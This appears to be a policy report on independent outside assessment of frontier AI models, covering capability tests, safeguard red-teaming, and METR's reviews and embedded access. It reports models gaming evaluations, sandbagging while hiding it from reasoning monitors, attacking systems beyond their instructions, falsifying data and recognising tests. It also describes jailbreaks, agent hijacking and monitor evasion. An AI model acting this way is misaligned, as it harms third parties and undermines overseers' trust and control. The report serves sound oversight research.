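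These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems. Some of the paused work was safety research, though OpenAI moved that to the new systems first. Strict isolation can also make the capability test less accurate, because a model without internet access may be unable to show what it could do online. Developers can simulate the internet, but the model may notice that it isn't real.

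The full precautions seem justified for a test of advanced hacking, because an escape can damage other companies, as it did in July. They are harder to justify for a small model that resembles ones the developer has already tested. To decide which models need them, a developer needs a rough idea of each model's ability before the dangerous tests begin, and OpenAI got this wrong in July.

Around the beginning of December, OpenAI proposed requiring all leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. A common rule would keep careful companies from losing customers to careless ones. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could monitor their systems well enough.

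OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests to measure how close a model is to a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. Developers can calculate it during training without giving the model tools or asking it to attack anything, so it could provide the early estimate that was missing in July. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in how well they hack or how persistently they pursue a task. Developers would still need to leave a wide margin for abilities they discover only when the dangerous tests begin.

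## What can outside assessors add to the capability assessment?

In July 2026, OpenAI underestimated one of its own models and so left a dangerous test unmonitored. Outside assessors (people or organisations independent of the developer) might catch such a mistake because they use other methods and have less reason to share the developer's expectations. The Frontier Model Forum sorts their work into three functions: confirmation, where they check the developer's own assessment; robustness, where they test the model with their own methods; and supplementation, where they lend the developer expertise or staff.

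| Function | Capability assessment | Mitigation assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Check whether laboratory questions test the skill that attackers lack; rerun tests with results near a threshold | Check whether the evidence supports the claim that safeguards reduce harm to an acceptable level |
| Robustness | Measure the model's abilities with the assessor's own tasks | Attack the safeguards as a malicious user would |
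| Supplementation | Provide specialists or data for tests the developer can't design alone | Provide extra testers, or experts who know how to disguise a dangerous request |

Outside assessors can confirm a developer's findings in three ways. They can rerun the developer's tests (replication), examine whether those tests measure the right thing (methodology review), or review the whole argument from results to conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's Risk Reports. Each method misses some errors. Rerunning a badly chosen test produces the same misleading score, and assessors who only read about a test won't discover faults in the software that ran it.

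The simplest thing outside assessors can do is repeat the developer's tests, but they need nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.8% when OpenAI tested it on virology questions written by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio ran its virology test on a pre-release version, which scored 57.8% on the questions it didn't refuse. The similar scores make a serious error in running the test unlikely, but they aren't evidence that virology questions are a good measure of danger.

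### Reviewing the gpt-oss tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. Attackers could retrain these models to remove refusals or add dangerous skills, so OpenAI tried to do the same before the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold.

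OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work because few organisations could repeat it. Retraining a large model takes computing power and skills that are rare outside the leading developers, as the company explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

METR (2025), one of the reviewers, read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. After questioning the researchers, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

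Several of METR's requests to OpenAI concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to fix faulty laboratory procedures. By METR's count, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Whether OpenAI rated a retrained model High could therefore depend on its ProtocolQA score. METR asked OpenAI to check the test again and to train the model on material that resembled it more closely.

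OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and reran all the models on a corrected version, which lowered their scores. To try to raise scores, it also added training examples in which o3 had inserted errors into biology procedures. The reviewers therefore weren't simply pushing OpenAI to find more danger.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. It took up five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out more ability, but only two of its six for additional tests. METR was satisfied with the response to five of its six urgent points.

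In the sixth, METR wanted to know which results would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process" and later said it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. METR could therefore help make the measurement more accurate, but it didn't know what score would have counted as dangerous.

OpenAI's later decisions make this omission look more serious. In 2025, OpenAI placed o3 below High. In 2026, it treated Astra as High after a similar pattern of results on a slightly different set of biology tests. Astra was above OpenAI's marks on three of the four tests, with ProtocolQA again the exception. OpenAI had become more cautious about models near the threshold, which may justify the different treatment, but a reviewer who sees only the method can't check whether the company applies its standard consistently.

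OpenAI also kept the review narrow. Reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. The threat model covered attackers with few resources. It left out, for example, a biology start-up that spent heavily to retrain the model and then released the result publicly. This gap is substantial because OpenAI can't take back the weights once it has released them.

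### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Assessors who bring their own tests don't depend on the developer's choice of method, but their tests can fail too. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

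GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
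|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out removed all the data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate rules out very little.

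METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had been able to give an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it had also found cheating, in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible because full automation is a demanding standard, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements. If cheating had also distorted OpenAI's scores, METR could have repeated the error.

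The AI Security Institute got a much clearer result on hacking. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected research systems in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

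Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons to be cautious about the results: the network had automated protection but no defenders responding to the attack, one important Windows security feature was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. But the institute thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could have improved the models' results. The test is strong evidence that Astra was a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, but weaker evidence about how either model would do against a well-defended company.

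Astra had already reached the top score on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark that OpenAI used, so harder tests were useful. Zero Energy almost immediately became much less useful for measuring the best models. A test by the security firm Irregular stayed useful for longer. It gives models current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge, so the test could still be used to find the limits of their abilities.

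### Borrowing specialists and their data

Developers also bring in outsiders for tests that their own staff lack the knowledge or legal permission to run. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which can work with classified information, tested Claude Opus 4 and gave Anthropic an expert assessment. But the agency's results were high-level, so Anthropic could do little to check how the agency had reached them.

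In biology, outsiders can provide unpublished experimental results, which a model can't have memorised. OpenAI wanted to find out whether Astra could help an expert design a new biological threat, without asking it to design one. Velocity Bio, a company that develops laboratory tests for drug research, had unpublished measurements of how 411 small changes to a human protein affected its function. OpenAI gave Astra about half of the measurements and asked it to predict the rest.

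Astra scored 0.40 out of a possible 1 on this test, below OpenAI's provisional warning mark of 0.60. It also scored below the marks on three similar tests, one of which used unpublished data on how bat coronaviruses enter cells. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached its Critical level in biology.

OpenAI also consulted 14 outside experts when it set most of the warning marks. The company acknowledged that choosing a mark was difficult and that the experiments were less relevant to a real threat than the abilities they were meant to represent. For example, predicting how a change affects a harmless protein is a useful skill for designing a pathogen, but a model that does this poorly might still help an expert in other ways.

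Specialists can also use the model directly. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model. The experts then rated how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Experts can recognise errors that a general tester would miss, but they are less reliable at judging what a novice could do with a correct answer. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found much less benefit than the models' scores on written questions had suggested.

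Outside assessors who contribute to a developer's own assessment strengthen it but don't provide an independent check, because the developer still decides what to test and how to use the answers. SecureBio has both written questions that OpenAI uses and tested Astra by its own methods. A helpful-only version of Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks on SecureBio's test of evading DNA-order screening, although SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the approach would work in practice. None of OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level covered that skill.

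### What assessors need to see

A helpful-only model matters most when the questions are dangerous, because the ordinary model may refuse to answer them. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% if OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 90% if it counted them as right. OpenAI's warning threshold was 80%, so an assessor with only the ordinary model couldn't tell whether its real ability was above or below that. METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions, and SecureBio received a similar version of Astra.

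Assessors also need to read the model's reasoning, which can show whether it failed, cheated or deliberately held back. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 instead when comparing how often models realised they were being tested.

But visible reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly every question Sol had deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Assessors therefore can't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that a low score is genuine.

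The developer's own test results help assessors decide what to examine, and METR couldn't have reached its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Assessors also need a version of the model close to the one the public will use, since later training can change what a model does. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo had a nearly final version of Astra. For gpt-oss, METR had to base its recommendations on results from o4-mini.

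Lack of time often limits outside assessors most. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so an assessor with three days, as Apollo had, could not finish a run, correct a mistake and repeat the run. The AI Security Institute couldn't complete its planned tests of whether people could monitor Astra during long tasks. Running more copies at once helps researchers collect data but doesn't give them more time to notice that a test is faulty.

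Wider access also creates danger. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's cyber tests. The institute gives agents internet access and turns off some safety filters in such tests. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for riskier evaluations. These controls are necessary because an assessor with far fewer staff than OpenAI may have to contain the same model.

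Developers attach conditions to this access. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment depend on the result, and requires them to submit publications for approval. It had METR remove from the gpt-oss review a comparison with a confidential draft. METR said OpenAI's approval process hadn't changed its conclusions about either gpt-oss or GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight.

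### What a model tends to do

Some outside tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. These tests don't fit neatly into either stage. Frameworks define capability thresholds by what a model can do, so a harmful tendency doesn't cause a model to reach a threshold. A tendency also isn't a safeguard that the developer can add or remove like a filter, although OpenAI accepts a model's good values as part of the argument that the remaining risk is low.

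Before Astra's release, the AI Security Institute tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions in simulated hacking exercises. Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The institute had switched off the classifiers that should block such attacks in the public product.

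OpenAI's own test with tempting targets had produced the opposite ranking, because GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked them and Astra never did. Apollo also found that Astra behaved better in one simulated research task, where it falsified data in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's result is a good argument for independent methods, because it revealed a situation in which Astra, the newer model, was worse. A developer that relied only on its own test might have concluded that Astra was simply safer.

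The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. In earlier results from the institute, included in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked in 2 of 500. Clear instructions are therefore a useful precaution, but even a 0.4% rate would produce many attacks if customers ran the model millions of times in similar situations.

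Nobody knows how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real, and may have attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt. That would make the result less alarming but still concerning, because models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated. The same uncertainty also weakens reassuring results. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that the model was safe.

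METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because if OpenAI's staff could detect and report such behaviour, they would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. To tell whether a model misbehaves less or has learned to hide its misbehaviour, assessors would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a short test before release doesn't provide.

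The AI Security Institute based its test on attacks that models had already carried out against real software projects. It says that finding kinds of misbehaviour not seen in earlier models is still an open technical problem.

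## What can outside assessors add to the mitigation assessment?

Outside assessors can test a developer's safeguards by attacking them, or review the developer's whole argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An attack can expose a fault that nobody suspected, but it doesn't show how much the fault adds to the risk. A reviewer can judge that, but usually has to rely on the developer's own description of its safeguards. Much of the public evidence comes from work that two government institutes and METR did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026.

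### Find, repair, test again

In May 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks in prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the prototypes, and the testers tested them again, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

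The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they revealed faulty settings that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation.

By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and its attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start. This is good evidence of improvement, but the testers could apparently still find universal attacks.

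OpenAI also ran three other campaigns to test its biological safeguards, which took more than 5,000 hours in total. For ChatGPT agent, VentureBeat reported that red teamers submitted 110 attacks. It also reported that the fast classifier had 96% recall for biology and the slower monitor had 84% recall for material related to weapons. If both figures hold for the same dangerous conversations, the two in sequence would catch about 81% of them (0.96 × 0.84). The model's refusals and account bans would have to handle the rest, nearly one in five.

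The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for a different danger, that an attacker might hijack ChatGPT agent. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. It found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

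CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. After more analysis, it found a way around those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws mainly threatened individual users, so they were less serious than the harms that frontier AI frameworks cover, but OpenAI had released the product with them.

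Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Blocking only that jailbreak would have left the system open to others of the same kind. Anthropic's account doesn't say how many testers took part, how many hours they spent or how many flaws they found, so readers can't tell whether later versions took longer to break.

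### Bug bounties and expert teams

Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI set up a bounty programme for ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards. In Anthropic's experience, public bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while expert teams find complex flaws that take deep technical knowledge to detect.

Bounty hunters usually know little about how the safeguards work, so their results are closer to what an ordinary attacker could achieve, whereas a government team with inside information may find flaws that an attacker would miss. But a low number of bounty reports could mean either that the safeguards are strong or that few people tried. A developer that wants to use a bounty as evidence should also record how many people took part and how long they worked.

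Anthropic says its own method of finding jailbreaks now matches its whole bounty programme. If that is true, the number of jailbreaks outsiders find is no longer the main reason the company needs them. They could still find kinds of attack that its method doesn't look for.

### What testers and reviewers need to see

To test safeguards, assessors need the product with the same filters, settings and account rules that users will encounter, rather than a helpful-only model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests also giving assessors clear rules about which content is prohibited and a list of known weaknesses, so they don't waste time rediscovering them.

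Assessors can still use a helpful-only model for comparison, to see whether a jailbreak has produced the full dangerous answer or only a poor version. Anthropic gave the institutes models with every level of protection from none to complete, and let them see the classifiers' scores during testing. OpenAI let the UK institute read its safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off individual safeguards so testers could examine the others.

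Real attackers don't have this help, so some of the flaws the institutes found would be very hard for anyone else to find. But attackers have more time and there are many more of them. Giving testers extra access is a reasonable way to make up for a short test, provided the developer reports what access each successful attack required.

Assessors who review a developer's whole safety argument need access to confidential documents more than access to the product. They have to know which activity the developer monitors, how often the monitors fail, and who can get to the model's weights. These details would also help an attacker, so the public version of a review has to leave many of them out.

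### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. Its first review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential evidence | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
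| METR's view of the risk | Very low, as Anthropic had concluded | Very low but not negligible, as Anthropic had concluded |
| Main disagreements | The model might hide harmful aims without writing about them; it might behave well because it recognised the tests | The tests might miss misaligned behaviour; Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities |
| After Anthropic's revisions | From 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 and 3 | 6 minor and 2 significant issues removed |

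In the first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look innocent. If it had, the model could have learned to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning while still acting on them, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would have missed them. Anthropic first answered that training had rewarded this only to a negligible degree. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the degree might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

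This is some of the best evidence for outside review, because Anthropic's own staff had got an important fact wrong and an attack on the finished product would probably not have revealed it. METR had less success verifying the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but managed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's. METR also couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much more effective compute it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models.

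The second review was more critical. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its time-horizon tests, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and thought the tests might have missed more. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims from those tests.

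METR also questioned how Anthropic had counted the answers to its staff survey. Five of the 16 employees had first answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher (two) or was likely to be able to within three months (three). Anthropic contacted all five and then counted their answers as negative. METR worried that the contact had put pressure on them, but it later saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A more basic fault was that the lowest answer option covered any chance below 50%, so the answer of an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted as evidence that the model was safe.

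METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would have been less confident without that record. A reviewer assessing a model before release doesn't have this evidence. Both reviews came out after the models they covered, so neither could have influenced the decision to release them.

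The issues that METR dropped after Anthropic revised the report concerned gaps in its reasoning or evidence. Fixing them made the argument clearer and more accurate, but didn't necessarily make the models safer. METR's recommendations could also improve safety. For example, METR advised Anthropic to monitor nearly 100% of activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, up from 10%.

### Checking monitoring and security from the inside

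Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request and see the result immediately. Internal monitoring and the protection of a model's weights are harder to check, because an outsider needs access to the company's network. Granting that access may also put at risk the systems that the developer wants to protect. Reviewing documents is a poor substitute for testing because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

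In early 2026, a METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. METR (2026) reported that he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since repaired. In one case, a software error had left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. A review of documents would probably have missed this error.

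Rein suspected that another 5 to 20 basic flaws remained. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch a given attack. METR concluded that his findings did not severely undermine the main claims in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. That is plausible because the report also relied on evidence that the model had no harmful aims and would have had limited ability to act on any.

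Much of Rein's confidence in the monitoring came from the models' limited knowledge of how it worked. He gave them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for evading Anthropic's controls and asked which were which. The best model got 59% right, when guessing would average 50%. A human researcher got about 90% right on a sample of 12. The safeguard therefore depended on the models' limited abilities, and it could fail with a more capable model even if Anthropic's controls stay the same.

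Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and OpenAI's framework both provided for outside checks on weight security. Rein's exercise covered only part of Anthropic's security and was not a full audit of its weight security. Audit results are also hard to publish, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help a thief. The public may learn that an audit took place but not how close the auditors came to the weights.

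METR has also tried a broader assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they monitored those models. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. Because METR assessed the companies at a set time instead of waiting for a release, it could cover models used only by the companies' own staff.

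### How much does a pass prove?

If testers fail to break a safeguard, they have shown only that they couldn't break it in the time they had. For example, CAISI at first judged the flaws it found in ChatGPT agent useless. If it had stopped there, it would have reported no workable attack on a product that had one. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that even expert teams may miss new attack methods, and that outsiders may discover the most dangerous ones only after release.

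Fixing a dozen flaws makes a product safer, but it gives little evidence of whether few or many remain. Testers can learn more if two teams work independently and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws and another finds 12, including 6 of the first team's. The first team found half of the flaws the second team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain.

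This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are so hard to find that both teams miss them, more than 4 remain. Even so, readers would learn more from the overlap than from the number of repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say in their 2025 accounts how much the two institutes' findings overlapped.

The developers' case for outside testing is that it finds flaws, so it holds even if a pass doesn't prove that a product is safe. OpenAI argues that outside experts find problems its own teams might miss, and that a long collaboration is more useful than a single test before release. Anthropic likewise found that testers who know a system well can uncover more complex flaws. The results support both companies. Outsiders found flaws in a released OpenAI product and in monitoring that Anthropic was already using, and a single question from METR led Anthropic to correct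 its account of how it trained Opus 4.

Nobody knows what the companies' own teams would have found with the same time and access as the outside assessors, so the strongest evidence for using outsiders is the flaws they found in systems the developer already considered ready. Repeated testing is most useful for improving safeguards. It is convincing evidence that the remaining risk is small only if finding flaws takes much more effort in later rounds than in earlier ones, and developers rarely publish the figures needed to check this.

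### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can publish

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them for its research. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation, so a company can still put pressure on it.

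The government institutes don't depend on the companies for money, but work with them under voluntary agreements. UK AISI, the British institute, says it tests safeguards both to inform governments and to help developers improve. These aims are mostly compatible, but they could conflict if the institute found a flaw serious enough to warn the public about and the developer wanted to fix it quietly. Both UK AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, referred readers to the companies' own posts for details of the 2025 tests.

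Developers also have a lot of influence over the scope of outside assessments. An Anthropic employee proposed Rein's exercise, and it covered only some of the company's systems. Anthropic received his full 26-page report, while some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version.

Anthropic had a right to check METR's work before publication because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could also have blocked that review's publication, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could at least have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block publication.

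The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could remove confidential information from it but had no right to approve it. Any of them could also have left the project without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

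METR stood by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes those conclusions easier to trust. But because of the compromises, readers can't tell from the report which company monitors its agents best, or whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

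## When is outside assessment required?

METR had to accept those compromises because no rule required the four companies to give it access. Outside assessment of frontier models still depends mostly on developers' promises. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review in narrow circumstances, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies. The European Union comes closest to legally requiring outside testing, though with broad exceptions. California and New York mainly require developers to publish what they do, while Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

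### Anthropic's rules for a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an outsider to review a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is "significantly redacted", meaning that the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge whether its conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

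The Trust can also ask for a public or private review of any Risk Report, or part of one. Anthropic gave it this power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers.

When METR reviewed the earlier Risk Reports, Anthropic hadn't concluded that any model had crossed the research threshold, so the redaction rule didn't apply. It's unclear whether the rule applies now, because it refers to individual models and Anthropic's November statement that it had met the threshold wasn't based on any one model. The company could argue that its next report doesn't need a review, but the Trust could settle the matter by asking for one.

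Reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also must not have a relative, partner or housemate at the company.

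Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They are free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review, but they can't publish confidential details such as a model's architecture or size.

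These are strong terms, and because a Risk Report includes both abilities and safeguards, the review covers both stages of the assessment. But reviewers judge Anthropic's argument and don't have to run their own tests. They also start too late to inform the decision of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have normally approved the report by the time it reaches the board. A critical review could still embarrass them. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's, and says it may require this later.

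About once a year, Anthropic also commissions outsiders to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the outsiders don't assess whether the company judged a model correctly.

### The promise of employee-like access

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, often for months, instead of getting access to a model for a few days. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team ongoing "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produced them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

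Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator's staff sometimes work alongside the bank's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't send its supervisor away. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's conflict rules for reviewers cover relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends.

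The companies then had to agree terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

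By 15 October, Anthropic had started giving a METR team the access it had promised, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted text.

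Few other evaluators have terms this good. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

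### What OpenAI's assessors can see

Four organisations make up the first group in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; access to approved staff |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a wider check of monitoring still to be agreed |
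| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to find and correct unwanted behaviour in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

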